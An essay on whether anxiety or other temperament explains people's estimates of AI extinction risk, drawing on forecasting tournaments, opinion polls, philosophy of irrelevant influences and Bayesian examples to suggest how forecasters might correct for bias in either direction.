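The concerned group expected powerful AI about as confidently as the sceptics did, but thought it would turn out worse. Someone who favours the temperament argument could compare them to people who fear snakes, who expect an encounter with one to go worse than other people do. But even a calm person would give the same answers if they found the arguments about AI's goals convincing.

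The two groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as humans were to large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see AI systems do something dangerous first. Perhaps temperament affects which kind of argument people trust, but it is not clear why anxiety in particular would make someone trust long theoretical ones.

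Confirmation bias is a competing explanation for why people who agree about the near future disagree so much about 2100. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they run little risk of being embarrassed by events. In the 2022 tournament, people who strongly believed in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range estimates. Calm people could show the same patterns, and sceptics can look for confirming evidence too.

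People's social circles may also matter. According to a reader who quotes the tournament report, about 42% of its experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. When the 2023 participants considered what might change their minds by 2030, one of the most informative factors for each group was whether its own peers had changed theirs.

Some of the disagreement may be about AI itself rather than temperament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the 2022 forecasts with what has happened since. On four tests of AI ability, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%. Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about AI, were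 further off. But across all the questions that now have answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy barely correlated with people's estimates of long-term risk.

The 2026 panel's answers about a smaller disaster are another reason to doubt that superforecasters are just calmer about everything. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public.

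### When public opinion moves

Trait anxiety changes slowly, so it can't easily explain beliefs that change quickly. Since 2023 the polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in April 2023, 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. It then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025). Some of these changes are within the polls' margins of error, but the fall from 46% to 36% probably isn't.

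The change since then has differed greatly by political leaning. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share among conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

For anxiety to explain this, liberals would have to have become much more anxious. If concern follows a bell curve, going from 42% to 61% means that the average liberal's concern rose by about 0.48 standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.3, trait anxiety would have had to rise by 0.48/0.3, or 1.6 standard deviations, making the average liberal in 2026 more anxious than about 95% of liberals were in 2023. Anxiety can't have risen anywhere near that much in three years. Some people may have started or stopped calling themselves liberal, but that seems unlikely to account for much of the change.

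Opinion has also shifted in other long-running polls. Pew Research Center polling shows that Americans have become more concerned about AI over the years (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026 (Knight, 2026, *Pew survey*). In Gallup (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

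The most dramatic recent figures come from polls that asked different questions, so they don't form a trend:

- In October 2025, 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Android Central (2025) adds that YouGov conducted this survey for Yahoo with 1,770 adults.
- In a poll of 3,008 registered voters around the start of June 2026, only 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, as Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports.
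- Politico's poll of 13 to 15 September 2026, just after Jacob Coxon's resignation, found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI someday destroying humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 17% were "almost certain" it could, with Harris and Trump voters evenly represented among them.
- Later that month, 73% told pollsters they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

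The 27% and 63% figures don't show that belief in extinction jumped over the summer, because "likely" is much stronger than "moderate risk". Some of the growth in concern also came before the September news. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) describes Chapman University's yearly survey of Americans' fears, in which AI reached the top ten for the first time. Chapman collected its answers in the spring, and the AI fears in the top ten were about harm to politics and the economy, not extinction.

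Jain also found that a quarter of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. If fear explained most of these answers, we might expect more people who think extinction likely to treat AI as a priority. Many people seem to believe that extinction is likely without being very troubled by it.

YouGov's April 2023 poll, which covered nine possible causes of human extinction, gives another reason to doubt that general fearfulness explains much. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But the two groups were about equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%.

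Even with these changes, temperament could still affect who worries most at any given time. Children are taller than they were a century ago because they eat better, but tall parents still tend to have tall children. In the same way, news could raise everyone's estimate of AI risk while anxious people's estimates stayed a little above the rest.

Anxious people might also react more strongly to alarming news. Suppose two people both start at 5%, and Coxon's resignation raises the calm one's estimate by 1 log-odds unit and the anxious one's by 1.3. They would end up at about 12.5% and 16%. Most of the increase would be due to the news, but another alarming story would widen the gap between them. Over several years the gap could exceed the 0.6 units in the earlier calculation, unless the anxious person also reacted more strongly to reassuring news.

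This is probably the most plausible way for temperament to matter, and the polls can't rule it out because they didn't measure anxiety. But the larger rise in concern among liberals than among conservatives doesn't give it much support. If liberals' concern rose more because they are more anxious people, they would probably also have been more concerned than conservatives in 2023, when GPT-4 was new and the warnings were already in the news, but they were not.

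A pollster could test the idea by measuring people's trait anxiety now, then asking them for their P(doom) before and after the next big AI story. If anxious people react more strongly, their estimates should rise more than other people's. The pollster should also ask again a few months later, since some of the increase may come from anxiety that fades with the story.

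## If anxiety did raise an estimate, would that be a reason to reject it?

If a pollster ran that test and found that anxious people's estimates rise more than other people's after alarming news about AI, critics would have good evidence that anxiety raises some people's P(doom). That alone wouldn't justify ignoring those people, because the larger rise might have been the right response to the news. Even if it was too large, their estimates might still be useful.

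### Checking the sum first

People commit the genetic fallacy when they reject a claim only because of where it came from. In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis called a common version of this Bulverism, after an invented character named Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only says that because he is a man. Bulver realises that he will never need to refute anyone, because he can assume that his opponents are wrong and explain what led them to their mistake.

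Lewis gives the example of someone who does their accounts and concludes that they have plenty of money in the bank. If you suspect wishful thinking, you have to check the arithmetic, because studying their psychology won't tell you whether the money is there. Their psychology may help explain a mistake, but only after you have found one. In a passage that a reader quotes under *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis adds that all beliefs have causes and that a reason is one special kind of cause. Bulverists assume that they have reasons and that other people have only causes.

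Anyone who says that people fear AI because they are anxious, or that sceptics are in denial, without first finding a fault in their arguments, is making Bulver's mistake.

But Lewis's example is an easy case, because anyone can check a sum. Most people can't check an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, so they have to decide how far to trust the person who gives it. If you had only the account holder's word for the balance, you would want to know whether they were prone to wishful thinking.

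### When a cause is a reason for doubt

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) examines when the cause of a belief should make us trust it less. An influence is irrelevant if it affected what someone believes but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. An anxious temperament would fit this definition if it raised someone's estimate of AI risk, because a person's anxiety doesn't affect what AI will do.

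The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought such influences shouldn't trouble us, because if you have good evidence for a belief, you can count yourself lucky that your upbringing inclined you towards it. Vavova replies that this would let people ignore even the clearest signs of error. If you learn that someone hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt it, although the hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine.

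On the other hand, irrelevant influences affect nearly everything we believe. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people who had studied at Oxford in his day tended to accept a distinction between two kinds of truth, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen had chosen Oxford more or less on a whim, and it disturbed him that he might have believed the opposite if he had gone to Harvard. Yet if we gave up every belief we found had been influenced in this way, we would have hardly any left.

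Roger White argues in a 2010 paper, "You Just Believe That Because…", that such an influence does not by itself undermine a belief. As Vavova describes his view, Cohen should worry only because other clever people disagree with him, or would have. If White is right, telling forecasters that they are anxious adds nothing to what they already know, which is that well-informed people's estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of more than a hundred. That disagreement may be a reason to revise their estimate, whether or not they are anxious.

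White also doubts that people need independent proof of their own reliability before they can trust their reasoning. Nobody could provide such proof for all their beliefs at once, so requiring it would lead to doubting everything.

Vavova agrees with White about that demand but thinks an influence can matter even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed the whole population, nobody would dissent, but people who found out about the brainwashing should still doubt the beliefs it gave them. Vavova holds that you must revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the arguments that led you to it.

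Vavova imagines an experiment in which you watch a short video and then read data that convince you that pet therapy helps elderly patients. The experimenters then tell you that half of the videos contained hidden cues that made people misread the data, but they won't say which video you saw. You now have to be less confident that pet therapy works. You can't argue that since it works and you believe it does, you must have seen a video without the cues.

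How much less confident you should be depends on how likely the cues are to have affected you. Suppose someone who saw the harmless video should be 90% confident, and someone who saw the one with hidden cues should treat the data as worthless and be 50% confident. If you think you are equally likely to have seen either video, you should be about 70% confident. If there is only a 30% chance that you saw the one with hidden cues, you should be 78% confident.

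The case of an anxious forecaster is less clear. To apply Vavova's condition, they would set aside the arguments about AI and ask whether they have other grounds for thinking that people like them get such questions wrong. They would find evidence that anxious patients overestimated their own worries, but little evidence that anxiety distorts judgments about other people or the wider world. That gives them some reason to doubt their estimate, but not a very good one.

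They would also need to know in which direction anxiety had moved their estimate and how far, and "you're just anxious" suggests only the direction. Vavova points out that people generally can't correct for an influence without knowing how it has affected them, which is why the condition requires them to revise only as far as they can.

Other philosophers have defended milder responses than giving up a belief. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, says that a religious believer who learns that their faith is due to their upbringing could reasonably become slightly less confident. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases" in which learning about an influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief, and argues that people in such cases have a reason to look into the question further. An anxious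 person's P(doom) is probably a gray case, so it makes sense for them to check their estimate before changing it.

### What an anxious person's alarm is worth

Other people also have to decide how much weight to give an anxious person's warning. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real and then hears a judge raise the alarm. A calm judge raises the alarm 80% of the time when a danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't. An anxious judge does so 90% and 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the listener's new probability should be

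$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{danger}) \times 0.1}{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{danger}) \times 0.1 + P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no danger}) \times 0.9}.$$

This is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.27), or about 23%, for the calm judge and 0.09/(0.09 + 0.45), or about 17%, for the anxious judge. The table adds two other judges and shows what the listener should think when a given judge stays quiet.

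| Judge | Raises the alarm if the danger is real | Raises it if there is no danger | Listener's estimate after an alarm | Listener's estimate after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80% | 30% | 23% | 3.1% |
| Anxious | 90% | 50% | 17% | 2.2% |
| Complacent | 20% | 5% | 31% | 8.6% |
| Always alarmed | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

The anxious judge's alarm should still raise the listener's estimate, but only about 60% as far, in log-odds, as the calm judge's would.

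An alarm is worthless only if the judge is equally likely to raise it whether or not the danger is real, as the last judge in the table is. Even then, the listener should return to their starting estimate of 10%, because a worthless warning isn't evidence that there is no danger.

The anxious judge's silence is more reassuring than the calm judge's. The complacent judge's silence offers very little reassurance, because this judge usually stays quiet even when the danger is real. People who discount anxious people's warnings about AI should therefore also discount reassurance from people who rarely worry about anything.

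Usually the listener doesn't know the judge's temperament. If they think the judge is equally likely to be calm or anxious, their estimate should be about 19% after an alarm. Learning that the judge is anxious would then lower it by only about two percentage points.

These figures are invented, but they probably don't understate the effect of anxiety. If trait anxiety correlates at 0.3 with people's estimates, the two judges would have to differ in anxiety by about one and a half standard deviations to differ this much in how often they raise the alarm. If they were closer in temperament, their alarms would differ less in strength as evidence.

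If both judges raise the alarm independently, the listener should raise their estimate to about 35%. If the calm judge is only repeating what the anxious one said, the second alarm adds much less evidence. In a community where everyone reads the same posts, whether people reached their estimates independently may matter more than whether they are anxious.

### Anxiety that makes people look

Two people each believe there is a gas leak in their own kitchen. One lay awake worrying about a leak, bought a gas detector and got a high reading. The other noticed a faint smell, felt frightened and decided it must be gas. Neither would have formed the belief without being anxious, but the first person's reading is as reliable as one a calm neighbour would have got with the same detector.

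Even if someone wouldn't believe AI is dangerous without their anxiety, that isn't necessarily a reason to doubt them, because the anxiety may only have led them to read the research. Worriers say they look for more information when something stressful happens, and a calm person who never read the same research hasn't found any errors in it.

Looking for danger can mislead people if they stop only when they find something frightening. Suppose the gas detector gives a false high reading 5% of the time. Someone who tests a safe kitchen once a night for 20 nights has a 64% chance of getting at least one false alarm. If they tell the neighbours only about the false alarm, the neighbours will be misled, even though the detector worked as expected. Someone who reads arguments about AI until they find one they can't answer, and remembers only that one, makes the same mistake.

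It also matters whether a person gives only a number or explains how they reached it. The calculation about the judges treats each alarm as a signal that comes without reasons. If someone says 20% because that is how it feels, listeners have little to judge the estimate by except the person's record and temperament. But a reader who can judge one of Carlsmith's six premises directly doesn't need to know whether Carlsmith was anxious when he wrote it.

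Temperament can still matter when an author gives an argument. Some steps depend on judgment, and few readers can check all of them. An anxious author might also give eight good reasons to expect disaster and leave out five good reasons not to, and a reader who checked only the eight would find nothing wrong. Readers can look for such omissions, without assessing the author's temperament, by asking somebody who disagrees what the argument left out.

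### Can a good argument rule out terror?

In the discussion under his LessWrong essay, Valentine made the more radical claim that hardly any argument for doom could help us tell which of two worlds we are in, and that "it doesn't matter how sound the argument is." In one world, we are heading towards an AI catastrophe. In the other, people are subconsciously terrified and project their terror onto the world, and they agree with one another because they are all doing this.

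If "sound" has its usual meaning in logic, this is wrong. A sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, so there could be a sound argument that we are heading for catastrophe only if we really are.

Valentine seems to mean arguments that people find compelling, which gives him a stronger case. Suppose frightened people would produce an argument that convinced their friends 90% of the time, whether or not the danger was real. The fact that their friends were convinced would then be no evidence that the danger was real.

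But researchers outside the group who aren't frightened can also look for mistakes in an argument's premises and run experiments on the parts they can test. If such an argument would survive this testing 60% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, its survival should raise someone's estimate of the danger from 10% to 25%. Fear may affect which arguments people find convincing, but it can't make an AI system behave dangerously in someone else's laboratory. One reader replied similarly to Valentine that support from outside experts and some experimental evidence should count for something unless the psychological effect is overwhelmingly strong.

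Another reader pointed out that AI could be dangerous even if the people who say so are terrified, and safe even if they are calm. Valentine's own comparison supports this. He imagines someone having a panic attack in a burning building, and says that proof of the fire doesn't make the panic go away. That is true, but the panic also doesn't show that there is no fire. Whether AI is dangerous and whether terror distorts people's thinking are separate questions, and both need evidence.

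Even a strong suspicion that fear has raised an estimate might not change what people should do. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 20% decides there is a 50% chance that fear has made all their arguments worthless. If they would put the risk at 5% without those arguments, their new estimate should be 12.5%. That is much lower, but it would still justify a good deal of work to prevent a catastrophe.

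Valentine's proposed check in January 2028 doesn't rely on arguments, but it may not show whether the fear comes from anxiety or from a real danger, because people would also sound more desperate as a real danger approached. A reader of *Consider chilling out in 2028* added that most people they knew who expected powerful AI fairly soon had 2032 to 2037 in mind, so an uneventful 2028 would hardly count against them.

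Another reader there suggested, more usefully, that forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive matter for planning but matter even more to people who are drawn to stories of doom. If people spend far more time on those dates than planning requires, that is some evidence that emotion is guiding them. But someone else in the discussion gave a practical reason to concentrate on early dates, which is that people need to act now if AI is coming soon. Researchers would have to decide how much attention the dates deserve before they could say people were giving them too much.

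Even if somebody found that the estimates were distorted, fear might not be the cause. One reader of the essay couldn't see why trauma should be the first explanation to consider. Group loyalty, a desire for attention, or overconfidence in long arguments could also make estimates too high, and each would need a different remedy.

### Calm people have temperaments too

The philosopher and psychologist William James thought that temperament had shaped much of the history of philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this view to essays he wrote in the late 1870s, but his best-known account of it is a 1906 lecture, *The Present Dilemma in Philosophy*. He says there that philosophers give only impersonal reasons for their conclusions, but their temperament "loads the evidence" and biases them more strongly than any of their stated premises. He adds that they suspect people of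 the opposite temperament of being incompetent.

James applied this to everyone with a strong temperament, including himself. He says nobody in public debate can claim better judgment just because of their temperament. This applies equally to an anxious person who claims to be more alert to danger and a calm person who claims to be more level-headed. Either might be right, but they would need evidence, such as a good record of forecasts.

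James divided thinkers into the "tender-minded", who reason from principles and tend to be optimistic, and the "tough-minded", who prefer facts and tend to be pessimistic. The forecasters who debated AI in 2023 showed the opposite pattern, since those who trusted theory expected a worse outcome than those who wanted facts. But James admitted that his types were somewhat arbitrary and that most people are a mixture.

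His explanation fits some calm people better than anxious ones. He says people want a universe that suits their temperament and believe in any picture of the universe that does. An anxious person doesn't usually want the world to end, but a person who values feeling safe does want to hear that it won't.

In *sam's Shortform*, a LessWrong user describes this happening to them. After first meeting the arguments about AI risk, sam developed "barely-above-subconscious coping mechanisms", most of which were reasons why the present kind of AI would not lead to superintelligence. In the weeks before the post, those reasons had stopped reassuring sam emotionally, and sam was having nightmares. Until then, sam's fear of AI had been part of the reason they were calmer about it. A personality questionnaire might not have detected this, and a critic who looked for anxiety only among people with a high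 P(doom) would have missed it.

That doesn't show that the reasons were bad. A correct argument can be comforting, and sam seems to have stopped believing these reasons because of a change of feeling, which is no better a guide to the truth. Lewis's rule applies here too, so someone would have to check whether the reasons were any good.

Another writer on the forum suggested that a prominent sceptic dismissed AI risk because thinking about it made him anxious. The usual advice to someone with irrational fears is not to dwell on them, so avoiding the subject would feel healthy and rational to him. The writer fairly called this speculative psychoanalysis. It's also Bulverism, although the sceptic had apparently done the same first by describing the debate as a way for people to manage their anxiety.

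People can use pessimism to make themselves feel better. A reader of *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested that if the world is about to end, nobody has to deal with overdue bills or dirty dishes. So a high estimate might come from fear or from a wish to escape everyday problems, and a low one might come from a calm nature or from an attempt to avoid fear. If a critic can find a psychological explanation for any estimate, finding one is no evidence that the estimate is wrong.

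Vavova argues that Cohen did have reason to doubt the view he formed at Oxford. He thought Harvard was an equally good place to learn philosophy, yet students there reached the opposite conclusion, so he could have been the one who was wrong. Similarly, if temperament affects people's estimates of AI risk, and we have no independent reason to think that either anxious or calm people judge such risks better, then both groups should be less sure of their estimates.

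Correcting for anxiety at the generous rate of 0.6 log-odds units per standard deviation would lower a 20% estimate to about 12% for someone one standard deviation more anxious than average, and raise a 1% estimate to about 1.8% for someone one standard deviation calmer. Critics usually ask only for the first correction. That might be justified if calm people were known to judge such risks accurately, but experiments have not settled even whether calm people are too optimistic about their own lives.

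### How forecasters could correct themselves

Forecasters who suspect that their temperament has affected their estimates can start by listing reasons why the catastrophe might not happen. Among volunteers in Rome, similar techniques lowered calm people's estimates as much as anxious people's, so listing reasons doesn't correct for anxiety in particular. A forecaster who listed only reasons against the catastrophe could end up with an estimate that is too low.

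A fairer approach would be to list the ways the disaster could happen, and separately the ways it could fail to happen, before choosing a number. An anxious person should probably spend more time on the second list and a calm person on the first. They could then show both lists to someone who disagrees and ask what is missing.

Forecasters can also score their other predictions. Suppose someone gave a 30% chance to each of 200 bad outcomes, and 20% of them happened. In log-odds, their estimates were too high by about 0.54. If the same error affects their P(doom) of 20%, the corrected figure is about 13%. With only 50 predictions, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so a short record justifies only a small correction. Forecasters should also score good outcomes separately, to see whether they overestimate every probability or only those of bad outcomes.

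The same error may not carry over to extinction, but this correction works just as well for calm people who underestimate danger.

A third method is to ask people of different temperaments to check each step of an argument. They should write down their probabilities before they talk, so that the most confident person doesn't influence the rest. If an anxious checker and a calm one agree on four steps out of five but give 80% and 40% for the other, that step alone will make their final estimates differ by a factor of two. They will then know where they disagree and can look for evidence about that step. They may still not agree, since the forecasters who argued for eight weeks in 2023 hardly changed their minds.

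James thought discussion would be clearer if philosophers admitted their temperaments. Forecasters could do the same by publishing a trait anxiety score along with their P(doom). They would spend a few minutes and give up some privacy, but readers would no longer have to guess how anxious they are.

Any of these corrections can go too far, most obviously when two people make the same one. A forecaster who knows they are anxious might lower their estimate from 20% to 12% before publishing it. If a reader then makes the same adjustment, the estimate falls to about 7%. Before discounting a forecaster's estimate, readers should find out whether the forecaster has already lowered it.

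A correction for anxiety will also be too large if the belief caused the anxiety. If half of the link between anxiety and high estimates exists because expecting a catastrophe makes people anxious, the correction should be only half as big, and an estimate of 20% would fall to about 16%. There may be no reason to correct the estimate of someone who was calm until they read about AI.

Some critics want a much larger cut, such as from 20% to 1%. If each standard deviation of anxiety raises an estimate by 0.6 log-odds units, anxiety could justify that only for someone more than five standard deviations above average. Critics would therefore have to justify most of the cut with arguments about AI.

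An anxious forecaster may be tempted to lower their estimates to avoid looking frightened. Doing so would make their forecasts worse if the events they have given a 20% chance have happened about 20% of the time.
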